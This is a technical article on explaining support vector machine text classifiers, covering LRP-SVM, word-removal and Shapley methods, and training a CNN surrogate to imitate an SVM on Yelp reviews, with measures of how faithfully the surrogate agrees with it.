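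Suppose the SVM has one complaint at (0, 1) and one piece of praise at (1, 0), both with weight 1, and γ = 1. The average of "the awful food" is (0.5, 1), at squared distances of 0.25 and 1.25. So f = 0.78 − 0.29 = 0.49 and g = 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. The only pair has w = (−2, 2) and a midpoint of (0.5, 0.5):

| η | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
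| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals equal g here because the two support vectors have the same length and weight. In general, the total depends on η and only approximates g. The approximation is best when one pair dominates, or when the classes are far apart and the nearby support vectors within each class are close together.

Bley and colleagues suggest setting η to 0.4 log₁₀γ + 0.4, limited to the range 0 to 1, after rescaling the data so that the median distance between two training points is 1. This gives η = 0 for γ up to 0.1, 0.4 for γ = 1, and 0.8 for γ = 10. They chose the formula by experimenting on synthetic datasets with 20 features.

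A thousand support vectors in each class would make a million pairs, but the sum over pairs separates into one sum over complaints and one over praise, so the whole explanation takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the SVM.

The older linear approximation of Bach and colleagues requires a point x₀ where the score f is zero. One way to find it is to search along the line between the document and a document of the opposite class. Each coordinate's relevance is then (x − x₀) times the slope of f at x₀, both taken along that coordinate. The result depends on which zero the search finds. For the toy review, using the zero on the line toward the praise gives the two coordinates relevances of 0.19 and 0.38, while using the nearest zero gives each 0.27.

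### Tests on eleven datasets

Bley and colleagues tested their method, LRP-SVM, by removing features in order of relevance. They replaced the removed values with values resampled to fit the remaining features, which keeps the input more realistic than zeros would. After each removal, they recorded +1 if the SVM's label was unchanged and −1 if it had flipped. They then averaged these scores, with a lower average being better.

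LRP-SVM was best on six of the eleven datasets, second on two and third on three. These seven show the range of results:

| Dataset | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Sensitivity analysis | Occlusion | SHAP | LRP-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.704 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.589 | 0.586 | 0.884 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.354 |
| Diabetes Risk | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.634 | 0.318 | 0.336 | 0.234 |
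| Wine Quality | 0.460 | 0.355 | 0.559 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Catalyst | −0.043 | −0.047 | 0.606 | −0.186 | −0.040 | −0.116 |
| Car Evaluation | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.305 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
| Rice | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.709 | 0.696 |

Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its mean and records the change in the score. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of removing a feature over all possible orders of removal.

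LRP-SVM's clearest wins are on the first four datasets. Its other two wins are too small to count for much. On Breast Cancer, for example, it scored 0.503 and four other methods scored 0.505. On Rice it lost to sensitivity analysis, which was the worst method on most of the other datasets. The paper doesn't explain this surprising result.

SHAP might have done better with more removal orders. It used only ten random ones, which isn't many for the 784 pixels of the medical images in the first two rows. But using more would also have widened the gap in computation.

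Bley and colleagues measured how much each of the method's two parts contributes. Applying gradient times input to g instead of f improved its results on every dataset, and the propagation rules improved them further. The gains were largest for large γ, where the SVM's score has the most peaks and dips. When β = γ, the second step changes only η, so the further improvement must come from moving the point of comparison away from the origin.

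The eleven datasets are tables and small images with 6 to 784 features, and none contains text. Each feature means something by itself, unlike a coordinate of an averaged embedding. The test also records only whether the label flips. Since f and g always agree on the label, the test can't show whether an explanation of g is a good explanation of f.

### Dividing the relevance among words

If the SVM uses a bag-of-words, each of LRP-SVM's coordinates already corresponds to a word. When η is above 0, a word missing from the document can still get relevance, for instance if it is common in praise and its absence makes the review look more like a complaint.

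Averaged embeddings need one more step. Bley and colleagues neither describe nor test it, but their formula makes it easy, because it is linear in x once pᵢ and pⱼ are fixed. Replacing x with the average of the word vectors and splitting the constant part equally gives word t

Rₜ = (W·xₜ − ηc)/T,

where W = Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼwᵢⱼ and c = Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ mᵢⱼ·wᵢⱼ. This has the same form as the linear SVM's share, with W in place of the weights and −ηc in place of the bias. But W depends on the review, so the same word can have different scores in different reviews.

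Changing η raises or lowers the scores of all the words in a review by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The improvement from η in the ablation may therefore not carry over to word rankings, but the improvement from replacing f with g would.

In the toy example W is (−2, 2) and c is 0. The last two columns show how far each output falls when we remove a word and average the other two:

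| Word | Relevance | Fall in g | Fall in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.33 | −1 | −0.03 |
| awful | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| food | 0 | −0.5 | −0.24 |

"Awful" ranks first in all three columns, and removing it flips the label. The columns differ on the other two words. Under g, "the" is the strongest evidence against a complaint, but removing "food" raises the SVM's own score far more than removing "the" does. Without "the", the average moves to (0.5, 1.5), which is further from both the praise and the complaint. The ratio P/N rises a lot, while the difference P − N hardly changes.

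Which output to explain depends on how people use the SVM. If they act only on its label, explaining g is enough. If they use a threshold other than zero, they can subtract that threshold from the bias before rewriting the SVM. But a bank that ranks complaints by f, or converts f to a probability, needs an explanation of f.

### Methods that only query the SVM

Removing words one at a time measures each word's effect on f directly, for any kernel. A review of T words needs T + 1 evaluations of f. With 5,000 support vectors and 300 coordinates, one evaluation takes about 1.5 million multiplications, so a 100-word review takes around 150 million, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. LRP-SVM needs about fifty times less computation, but the difference matters only for large collections.

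Gholizadeh and Zhou did this with their Yelp SVM, which gave them word scores that didn't depend on their surrogate. They recorded the change in the probability of a bad review. That probability was at least 0.98 for all five correctly classified bad reviews that they print, and one word barely changes a probability that close to 1. The change in the score before conversion to a probability would have been a better measure.

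LIME and SHAP both remove several words at once, so they can detect words that substitute for each other. LIME then fits a linear model to the results. Both methods need more evaluations of the SVM than removing one word at a time. A 20-word review has over a million subsets of words, so SHAP has to sample them. Gholizadeh and Zhou rate the computation required as low for LRP, high for LIME and prohibitive for SHAP, but they describe a version of SHAP that retrains the model on every subset, which is unnecessary for a trained SVM.

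Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) show in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* that sampled Shapley values can be inaccurate. They compared sampled values with exact ones on Gaussian support vector regression, a close relative of the classifier. The error, measured as the sum of the relative errors over the features, was about 0.005 with 10 features and 200 samples, but still above 1 with 50 features and 10,000 samples.

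Their exact method removes a coordinate by replacing its factor in the Gaussian kernel with 1, so it needs no background data. It then computes the Shapley values with a recursion whose running time grows with the square of the number of coordinates. With 50 features it took about two seconds per input, while sampling methods limited to 500 samples took about 30. For the toy review it assigns −0.07 and 0.56 to the two coordinates, and these values add up to f rather than g. But the method explains coordinates, and once word embeddings are averaged, no kernel factor belongs to a single word. It therefore suits a Gaussian SVM on a bag-of-words better than one on averaged embeddings.

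### Choosing a route

The kernel and the form of the input mostly settle the choice:

| SVM | Route | Evaluations per document |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, bag-of-words | wᵢxᵢ for each word, with the bias separate | about 1 |
| Linear, averaged embeddings | w·xₜ/T for each word, with the bias separate | about 1 |
| Gaussian, bag-of-words | LRP-SVM for the label, exact Shapley values for the score | about 2 for LRP-SVM |
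| Gaussian, averaged embeddings | Word removal, with LRP-SVM as an untested faster option | T + 1, or about 2 |
| Another kernel | Word removal | T + 1 |

A surrogate is hard to justify in any of these cases. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) warns that a surrogate and the original model "may have completely different mechanisms to make predictions", and every method in the table works on the original. A surrogate is easiest to justify when someone else runs the SVM and it returns only a label. The weights and support vectors are then unavailable, and removing one word from a long review will rarely change the label, so most words would score zero. A network trained on those labels at least has a continuous score to divide among the words.

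## Training a convolutional network to imitate a support vector machine

In knowledge distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher, by training on its outputs. Bucilă and colleagues showed in 2006 that a single shallow network could match an ensemble of thousands of simple models, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues recount in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained students to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, which became the standard method. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to language models, where a student may also learn from whole texts or reasoning steps that the teacher generates.

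Most of this work aims to train a small, accurate student. A surrogate should instead reproduce the SVM's predictions, including its errors, so a surrogate that classifies reviews more accurately than the SVM has failed to imitate it.

### The Yelp procedure

Gholizadeh and Zhou started from 229,907 reviews of businesses in Phoenix, which Yelp released for a data challenge in 2013. They labelled one- and two-star reviews as bad and four- and five-star reviews as good, and left out three-star reviews. They drew 10,000 reviews for training and 20,000 for evaluation, with about the same number for each star rating. They deliberately kept the training set small because labelled text is often expensive and a small set could show whether the SVM overfitted.

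For each review, they averaged the word vectors from ConceptNet Numberbatch (version 17.06), a public set of pre-trained 300-dimensional embeddings, and trained the SVM on these averages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 on the training reviews and 0.84 on the evaluation reviews.

The SVM then labelled all 30,000 reviews, and the CNN trained on these predicted labels instead of the stars. The CNN uses the same embeddings and takes at most 100 tokens per review. It has 150 filters of each width (two, three and four words), followed by max-pooling and 40% dropout. Dropout switches off a random 40% of the pooled values at each training step. Training took five epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 30, for a total of 5,000 updates. On the 10,000 training reviews, the CNN's labels matched the SVM's with an F1 of 0.93.

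Finally, Gholizadeh and Zhou ran LRP on the CNN with iNNvestigate, a Python package for networks built in Keras on TensorFlow. The package doesn't support networks with a softmax, so LRP has to start from the scores before the softmax. They ran LRP separately on the bad reviews in the training set and in the evaluation set.

The text doesn't specify the SVM's kernel, the CNN's optimizer, the LRP rule or whether training also adjusted the embeddings, so anyone repeating the study will have to choose these themselves.

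### Predicted labels or continuous scores

The SVM's predicted labels leave out its probabilities. For example, two of the good reviews it misclassified begin "Not bad Had better had worse" and "Wonderful Wonderful wonderful". The SVM gave the first a probability of 1.0 of being bad and the second a probability of 0.59. Both are above one half, so the CNN had the same target for both reviews.

Write s for the CNN's score and y for the SVM's label, with +1 for bad and −1 for good. The usual loss for training on labels is

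log(1 + exp(−ys)).

For a review that the SVM calls bad, the loss falls from 0.31 at s = 1 to 0.05 at s = 3, whether the SVM was nearly undecided or very sure. Training therefore keeps pushing s upward. Training on the SVM's continuous score f instead minimizes

(s − f)²,

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. This matters for LRP because LRP divides s among the words. If s and f have the same sign but otherwise differ, the word scores add up to a quantity that the SVM never computed.

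Labels also carry little information about most words, because removing a single word rarely flips the label but usually changes f.

Soft targets, meaning probabilities or scores, have improved accuracy only slightly over hard labels. Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah (2019), in *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data*, trained recurrent networks to imitate BERT Large on four text collections. Accuracy on news topics was 93.17% with hard labels and 94.33% with soft targets, and on IMDB reviews it was 91.21% and 91.70%. The networks trained on soft targets also imitated BERT's internal representations, so the targets may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers attribute the small difference to BERT's confidence, because its probability for the predicted class on IMDB was typically about 0.999, which is almost the same as a hard label.

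These results probably understate the value of soft targets for a surrogate, because they measure accuracy instead of agreement with the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two in language models. An SVM's score also has no upper limit, so it still differs between reviews whose probabilities all round to 1.

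Distillation handles overconfident teachers by dividing the teacher's and student's scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. Stanton and colleagues note that at very high temperatures this is nearly equivalent to minimizing the squared difference between the scores. With an SVM as the teacher, one can minimize the squared difference directly.

Predicted labels are the right target when the SVM returns nothing else. Gholizadeh and Zhou also had the SVM's probabilities, so they could have used a continuous target. They were right to leave out the star ratings, which differ from the SVM's labels on 4,669 of the 30,000 reviews. Distillation often adds true labels to the loss, but adding the star ratings here would have trained the CNN to differ from the SVM on those reviews.

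### Choosing the transfer set

The SVM can label any document with very little computation, so the transfer set can include documents without known labels. In one of Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah's experiments, only 500 IMDB reviews per class had labels. A student trained on those alone reached 61.5% accuracy. A student also trained on BERT's outputs for the unlabelled reviews reached 89.1%, the same as BERT.

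Including documents that the teacher did not train on also helps. Stanton and colleagues trained teacher image classifiers on half of a dataset and students on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the unused half agreed with the teacher more closely than those trained on the reused half, and students trained on both agreed most closely. Gholizadeh and Zhou combined the training and evaluation reviews, which fits this result but left them no separate reviews for measuring agreement, although they could have used nearly 200,000 others.

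Those include the three-star reviews, which could be especially useful. Many probably have SVM scores near zero, and documents near the boundary constrain its position most.

Unlabelled collections can be very unbalanced, since complaints, for example, may be rare. In the Yelp study, Gholizadeh and Zhou suggest balancing them by selecting the documents that the SVM is most sure about in each class. This seems risky because, if every document in the transfer set has a score above 2 or below −2, a surrogate can put its boundary anywhere between those values and still match every label. Sampling from several ranges of the SVM score f would balance the classes without leaving this gap.

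The training documents should still resemble those that people want explained. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained a student model to imitate an image classifier, using the kind of images the classifier was made for, and the two agreed on 78.8% of test images. When they trained the student on photographs from an unrelated collection of scenes instead, agreement fell to 16.7%. A surrogate for an SVM that classifies restaurant complaints therefore probably shouldn't be trained on news articles.

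If there isn't enough suitable text, one can make more by altering existing documents. *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks* (2019) does this with a set of rules. For an SVM on averaged embeddings, an even simpler method is to shuffle the words. Shuffling doesn't change the average, so every copy keeps the original's SVM score, and training on these copies encourages the CNN to ignore word order.

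### How many documents, and when to stop

The number of documents needed depends on how closely the surrogate's form matches the SVM's. A linear SVM on 300-dimensional averages has 300 weights and a bias. If the surrogate is also linear in the average and trains on the SVM's continuous scores, 301 reviews are enough to recover the SVM exactly, provided their averages are affinely independent. The Yelp CNN has 405,000 weights in its filters alone, and no number of reviews guarantees an exact match, because the CNN computes a different kind of function.

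Two experiments by Stanton and colleagues show how much the difficulty of matching a teacher network varies. In the easier one, the teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, and a student with the same architecture was trained to imitate it on several hundred thousand unlabelled images. The two agreed on over 99% of test images. In the harder one, which used a larger network and photographs from 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest transfer set. The student again had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could have matched it perfectly, but the training procedure didn't find the right weights.

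A two-class SVM on averaged embeddings is a much simpler teacher than that. But Stanton and colleagues also found low agreement when they distilled sentiment classifiers on IMDB, so a close match may be hard to reach on text too. It is sensible to enlarge the transfer set in steps until the error against f on separate reviews stops falling.

The same error can determine when to stop training. Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah held out 10% of their labelled data and kept the version of the student with the lowest validation loss. For a surrogate, that loss should compare the CNN with the SVM, not with the star ratings. Five epochs may well be too few, because the usual reason to stop early is to avoid memorizing errors in the labels, whereas a surrogate should reproduce the SVM's errors. When Stanton and colleagues trained a student for 5,000 epochs instead of 300, its agreement with the teacher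 on the training images rose from 79% to 83%. That is a small gain for so much computation, but a small text CNN takes little computation to train. With label targets, longer training also keeps inflating the CNN's scores, which is another reason to prefer continuous targets.

### Matching the architecture to the SVM

Besides their different responses to word order, the two Yelp models differ in two more ways because of max-pooling. The toy models from earlier sections show all three differences. The linear SVM has w = (−1, 2) and b = −1 and uses the average embedding, and the CNN has two filters that each span two words:

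| Review | SVM score | CNN score |
|---|---|---|
| the awful food | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| food awful the | 0.5 | 2 |
| the the awful food | 0 | 3.5 |
| the awful awful food | 1.13 | 3.5 |

Reversing the words changes only the CNN's score. Adding an extra "the" lowers the SVM's score by diluting the average, but the CNN's score stays the same because its filters still have their maxima in the same windows. Repeating "awful" more than doubles the SVM's score and also leaves the CNN's unchanged.

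A CNN trained to imitate the SVM would do better than this one, which had no such training. But a maximum over short windows cannot compute an average over a long review, however the CNN is trained. Such a CNN can only approximate the effects of length and repetition through patterns that correlate with them in the transfer set.

A closer match is a network that averages the embeddings before its hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it computes

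x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ,

s = v·max(0, Ux̄ + c) + d,

where T is the number of words and U, v, c and d are learned. It can't respond to word order, and length and repetition affect its input exactly as they affect the SVM's. LRP also works on it without difficulty. With a small ε and the biases kept separate, word t receives

Rₜ = g·xₜ / T,

where g is the gradient of s with respect to the average. The direct explanations of linear and Gaussian SVMs on averaged embeddings have the same form, apart from a constant that is equal for every word.

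Without its hidden layer, this network is a linear SVM, so fitting it can test whether an SVM with an unknown kernel is linear. If a linear function of the average reproduces f exactly on more than 301 varied reviews, the SVM is linear, at least on those reviews, and the fitted weights explain it without a surrogate.

If the SVM isn't linear, its kernel can guide the design of the network's hidden layers. Liu and colleagues write polynomial and sigmoid SVMs as networks with one hidden layer, using a power as the activation function for the polynomial SVM and a hyperbolic tangent for the sigmoid SVM. The Gaussian SVM needs two hidden layers. Copying these forms exactly isn't ideal for LRP, because the epsilon rule works poorly with sigmoids and would assign relevance to the wrong coordinates in the Gaussian network. ReLU layers are generally a reasonable compromise. This choice matters mainly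 when the support vectors are unavailable, since neuralization can be used when they are available.

A CNN trained on the SVM's outputs might become insensitive to word order by itself. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a similar question with images in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*. They trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, and its predictions stayed the same for 92.5% of recoloured images. A student trained only to imitate the teacher's outputs on images that had not been recoloured reached 82.1%, compared with 71.3% for a network trained without a teacher. The student therefore gained about half of the teacher's advantage over that network.

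But the architectures in that experiment were similar, and the transfer was weaker from a transformer to a CNN. In another test, Ojha and colleagues altered images to fool the teacher. When the teacher was a CNN, these images also fooled the students that had imitated it 48% to 52% of the time, compared with 44% for an independent network. When the teacher was a transformer, imitation made almost no difference. An SVM that works on averages differs from a CNN at least as much as a transformer does, so it seems unwise to rely on such indirect transfer. Training on shuffled reviews teaches the CNN about order directly, but it doesn't fix the differences in length and repetition.

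The main argument for the CNN is that LRP has already been tested on this type of network, including in the newsgroup deletion experiments. The CNN can also score phrases, but this is a doubtful advantage for a surrogate, since a score for "not good" as a phrase may describe something the SVM can't represent.

The 100-token limit adds another difference. The SVM averages every word of a 250-word review, but the CNN receives only 100 of them. The other 150 have zero relevance by construction, even if they determined the SVM's label. Gholizadeh and Zhou don't report the length of their reviews, but Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah report average lengths of 108 words for Amazon electronics reviews and 235 for IMDB reviews. The simplest solution is to raise the limit to the length of the longest review.

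An averaging network should also divide by the number of words in the text, excluding padding. The Yelp review "Over priced and mediocre food" has five words, so software that pads it to 100 tokens adds 95 zero vectors. Dividing by 100 instead of 5 makes the average twenty times too small.

### Training on explanations as well as outputs

A student can agree with its teacher's outputs and still rely on different parts of the input. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

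L = L_outputs + λ[1 − cos(E_teacher, E_student)].

Each E is an explanation of the class that the teacher predicted, and λ sets how much the explanations count. The cosine is 1 when two explanations have the same proportions, whatever their size. For ordinary image networks, they used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that support a class. The table gives the student's agreement with its teacher on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

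| Training images per class | Outputs only | Outputs and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All | 81.2% | 81.6% |

The gain from explanation matching nearly disappears with enough data. Since the SVM can label as much text as needed, explanation matching may do little to improve the network's agreement with it on ordinary reviews.

Training on explanations helped more on unusual inputs. In a set of bird photographs, every water bird in the training images appeared over water and every land bird over land. The teacher had learned to ignore the background. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, students with four architectures agreed with the teacher on 56% to 59% of images after training on its outputs alone, and on 64% to 69% after training on its explanations too. Chance agreement is around 50%, so even the better students often followed the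 background.

A surrogate's explanations can reflect its own architecture if it isn't trained to match the teacher's explanations, which matters for the choice of a CNN to imitate a support vector machine. In another experiment, a transformer trained to match only a CNN's outputs gave explanations that varied with a period of 16 pixels as the image shifted, because it processes images in 16-by-16 patches. The CNN's explanations had a period of 4 pixels. Training the transformer to match those explanations gave its own explanations the same period.

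Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already applied the idea to text in *AD-KD*, training a six-layer BERT to match the word scores of a twelve-layer one. They computed the scores using integrated gradients with a single step, which is the gradient times the difference between the input and a padding token. The average test score on the GLUE collection of language tasks was 79.6, compared with 78.6 for imitating outputs alone. Wu and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores, which a surrogate for an SVM would need, so their student was not trained to distinguish words that count for a class from words that count against it.

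Other studies change what the student must match. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the student outputs the teacher's most important words along with the label. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) compares image maps for a model that estimates distances. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' method would not suit a surrogate, because their student still needs the teacher's word scores as input after training.

The most promising design for imitating an SVM comes from work on time series. In *Learning to Reason*, Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami (2026) replace a short stretch of the series with values from an example of another class and measure how far the teacher's output shifts. They train the student so that its output shifts by a similar relative amount. This requires only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher could be an SVM. They compared the student's explanations with the teacher's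 by four methods on seven datasets. In 27 of the 28 comparisons, the explanations were closer than after ordinary distillation.

For reviews, the equivalent would be to delete a word, record the change in f and train the surrogate to reproduce that change. With continuous targets this needs no special loss, because adding the shortened review to the transfer set with its own SVM score is enough. The surrogate would then also train on some texts with missing words, which makes deletion tests on it more trustworthy.

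In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) directly compared the LRP scores of teachers and students. Students that had imitated only the teacher's outputs matched its relevance maps less well than students that had also imitated its internal layers, and the gap was wider when students had only a quarter of the training data. An SVM has no internal layers, so its surrogate can imitate only outputs, as the weaker students did. Chormai and colleagues tested only images and left text for future work.

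One drawback of explanation matching is that someone must explain the SVM first. If word removal already gives good scores for 30,000 reviews, it can also score the next one, and the surrogate only saves time. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that explanations computed once before training and stored still improve agreement, which limits the extra computation. Matching also makes the result harder to check. A surrogate trained to reproduce word-removal scores should agree with them on its training reviews, so a fair comparison needs reviews not used in training.

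## Measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the SVM

Prediction fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the SVM's on a stated set of documents. It differs from accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with the true labels.

In the Yelp study, the SVM that Gholizadeh and Zhou trained mislabels 1,446 of the 10,000 training reviews, and their CNN surrogate mislabels 1,443. The two models are almost equally accurate, but their agreement could be anywhere from 71%, if they never made the same mistake, to almost 100%, if they made nearly all the same mistakes. They actually agree on 92.9% of the reviews.

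### Four measures

A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists accuracy, F-scores, squared error and distances between outputs as common ways to compare a surrogate with the original model. The first two need only a table of labels, which Gholizadeh and Zhou published for the training reviews:

| | CNN: good | CNN: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM: good | 4,684 | 259 | 4,943 |
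| SVM: bad | 454 | 4,603 | 5,057 |
| Total | 5,138 | 4,862 | 10,000 |

The agreement rate is (4,684 + 4,603)/10,000, or 92.9%. It is 94.8% for reviews that the SVM labels good and 91.0% for those it labels bad.

The F1 score treats the SVM's labels as the truth and leaves out the reviews that both models call good:

F1 = 2 × 4,603 / (2 × 4,603 + 259 + 454) = 0.93.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for agreement by chance:

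κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they used each label as often as these two do. Here it is 0.494 × 0.514 + 0.506 × 0.486 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.929 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86. Correcting for chance matters more when one class is rare. If an SVM labels 5% of documents as complaints, a surrogate that never predicts a complaint agrees with it 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

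The fourth measure is the mean squared difference between the two models' continuous outputs,

(1/n) Σ (s − f)²,

which also registers differences that leave the label unchanged. The label table isn't enough to compute it, but Gholizadeh and Zhou print both models' probabilities for 15 reviews. For a review that begins "Not bad but not great", the SVM's probability of a bad review is 0.44 and the CNN's is 0.19. Both models call the review good, but the squared difference is 0.06. The average is 0.0001 over the five printed reviews that the SVM correctly labelled bad and 0.028 over the ten that it misclassified. These are hand-picked examples, so the averages are only illustrations.

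Since probabilities barely change near 0 and 1, it is better to compare the scores behind them when both models provide them.

### How many of the SVM's errors the CNN repeats

Gholizadeh and Zhou don't report how often the two models are wrong about the same review, but their published tables determine it. With two classes, the models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong on B reviews, the SVM alone is wrong on 1,446 − B and the CNN alone on 1,443 − B. These must add up to the 713 disagreements:

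(1,446 − B) + (1,443 − B) = 713, so B = 1,088.

| | CNN right | CNN wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM right | 8,199 | 355 | 8,554 |
| SVM wrong | 358 | 1,088 | 1,446 |

The CNN therefore repeats 96% of the SVM's correct answers but only 75% of its errors. Half of all disagreements occur on the 14% of reviews that the SVM misclassifies.

This is a problem for model validation, because a validator usually wants explanations of errors. For one error in four, the surrogate gives the opposite label, so its word scores explain a decision that the SVM didn't make. For example, one two-star review begins "It was alright" and then complains about the lack of sauce. The SVM gives it a 0.32 probability of being bad and so misclassifies it, while the CNN gives it 0.70. LRP on the CNN can show which words led the CNN to classify the review as bad, but the validator needs to know why the SVM classified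 it as good.

The tables don't show which kind of error the CNN repeats more often. It could repeat between 55% and 87% of the SVM's false alarms, and miss between 61% and 100% of the complaints that the SVM missed. Cross-tabulating the true label, the SVM's label and the CNN's label would show this.

The CNN repeats 96% of the SVM's correct answers but 75% of its errors because two accurate models are often right together by chance but rarely wrong together. The gap doesn't mean that the CNN learned the SVM's errors less well. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures error consistency by applying Cohen's kappa to whether two classifiers are right or wrong on the same inputs. For the Yelp models, it is 0.71. Klein, Meven and colleagues prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that if two classifiers are equally accurate, this number can be read as the share of answers that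 one copies from the other, with the rest drawn independently. A CNN that copied the SVM on a random 71% of reviews and was independently right 86% of the time on the rest would produce the same two percentages.

Distillation between neural networks shows a similar gap. Stanton and colleagues distilled an IMDB sentiment classifier into a student of the same architecture. The teacher was right on 79.4% of the test reviews and the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. By the same calculation, the student repeated 65% of the teacher's errors and 92% of its correct answers. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, agreement rose to 90.8% and the share of repeated errors to 77%.

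### No held-out reviews

All the Yelp figures come from reviews in the CNN's transfer set, so they don't measure fidelity on new text.

Agreement can be much higher on the transfer set than elsewhere. In the image experiment by Stanton and colleagues where test agreement stayed below 80%, the student agreed with its teacher on 95% of the distillation images. The gap is probably smaller for the Yelp CNN, since it trained for only five epochs with heavy dropout, but that is a guess.

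### A control for agreement that isn't imitation

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second agrees with the third more often because it is more accurate than the first, not because it learned anything from the third.

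The Yelp study has no control to show whether the CNN agrees with the SVM because it imitates the SVM or because both are often correct. The obvious control is the same CNN trained on the star ratings of the same reviews. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) use this design in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They train two students with the same architecture and settings, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the true labels, and report the difference in their agreement with the teacher.

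The difference can be very small. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained students with the same architecture as their teachers. These are the shares of test inputs on which the control and the imitating student disagreed with the teacher:

| Task | Control | Imitating student |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.5% | 4.2% |
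| TinyImageNet photographs | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| The same, with altered training images | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 24.6% | 18.2% |

On images of house numbers, a student trained to imitate its teacher agrees with it 95.8% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than a control that never saw the teacher's outputs. Another student did as well as the imitator after training on the true labels mixed with equal probabilities for every digit, in place of the teacher's outputs.

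Where imitation increased agreement, it usually did so mostly on the teacher's errors. In the Shakespeare task, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on inputs the teacher got wrong and by just over 2 points on those it got right. Part of the reason is surely that a control already agrees with the teacher on most correct answers, which leaves less room for improvement. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat the copying of errors as a safety concern, but it is desirable in a surrogate. It also makes shared errors the best place to look for evidence of imitation.

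Suppose a Yelp control also made 1,446 errors and agreed with the SVM on 90% of the reviews. It would repeat 946 of the SVM's errors, or 65%. The surrogate would then lead the control by only 3 points in overall agreement but by 10 points in the share of the SVM's errors repeated. Nobody has published figures for such a control, so we don't know how much of the surrogate's 92.9% agreement comes from imitation.

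The size of the transfer set also matters. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that, on one image collection, using distillation instead of training on true labels raised students' accuracy by 25 percentage points when they had a tenth of the data, but by only 2 points when they had all of it. Gains in accuracy correlated strongly with gains in agreement with the teacher. A control should therefore be trained on the same documents as the surrogate.

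Stanton and colleagues use a stricter control, a student trained to imitate a different teacher. For Yelp, this would be a CNN trained on labels from a second SVM that was trained on different reviews. If that CNN agrees with the first SVM as often as the surrogate does, the surrogate has learned only what such SVMs have in common. In their image experiments, students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

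Auditors have used a similar comparison to find out what a black box relies on. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trained one transparent model on the risk scores that the Chicago Police assigned to people and another on whether those people were later involved in a shooting. The police said they used eight of the 16 features in the data. The other eight had no importance in the model trained on the scores but some in the model trained on outcomes. This is good evidence that imitating the scores captured something specific to the black box. But Tan and colleagues chose additive models because their parts can be compared directly, and they note that it isn't obvious how to compare two neural networks.

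### High fidelity without the original's accuracy

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that a surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still lose much of its accuracy. The study trains a neural network on a regression task, fits a linear surrogate to the network's outputs and fits a second linear model directly to the data. It measures fidelity as

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs).

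On medical insurance costs, the surrogate reproduced most of the variation in the network's predictions, with a fidelity of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data. R² against the actual costs was 0.67 for the surrogate, 0.78 for the linear model and 0.87 for the network.

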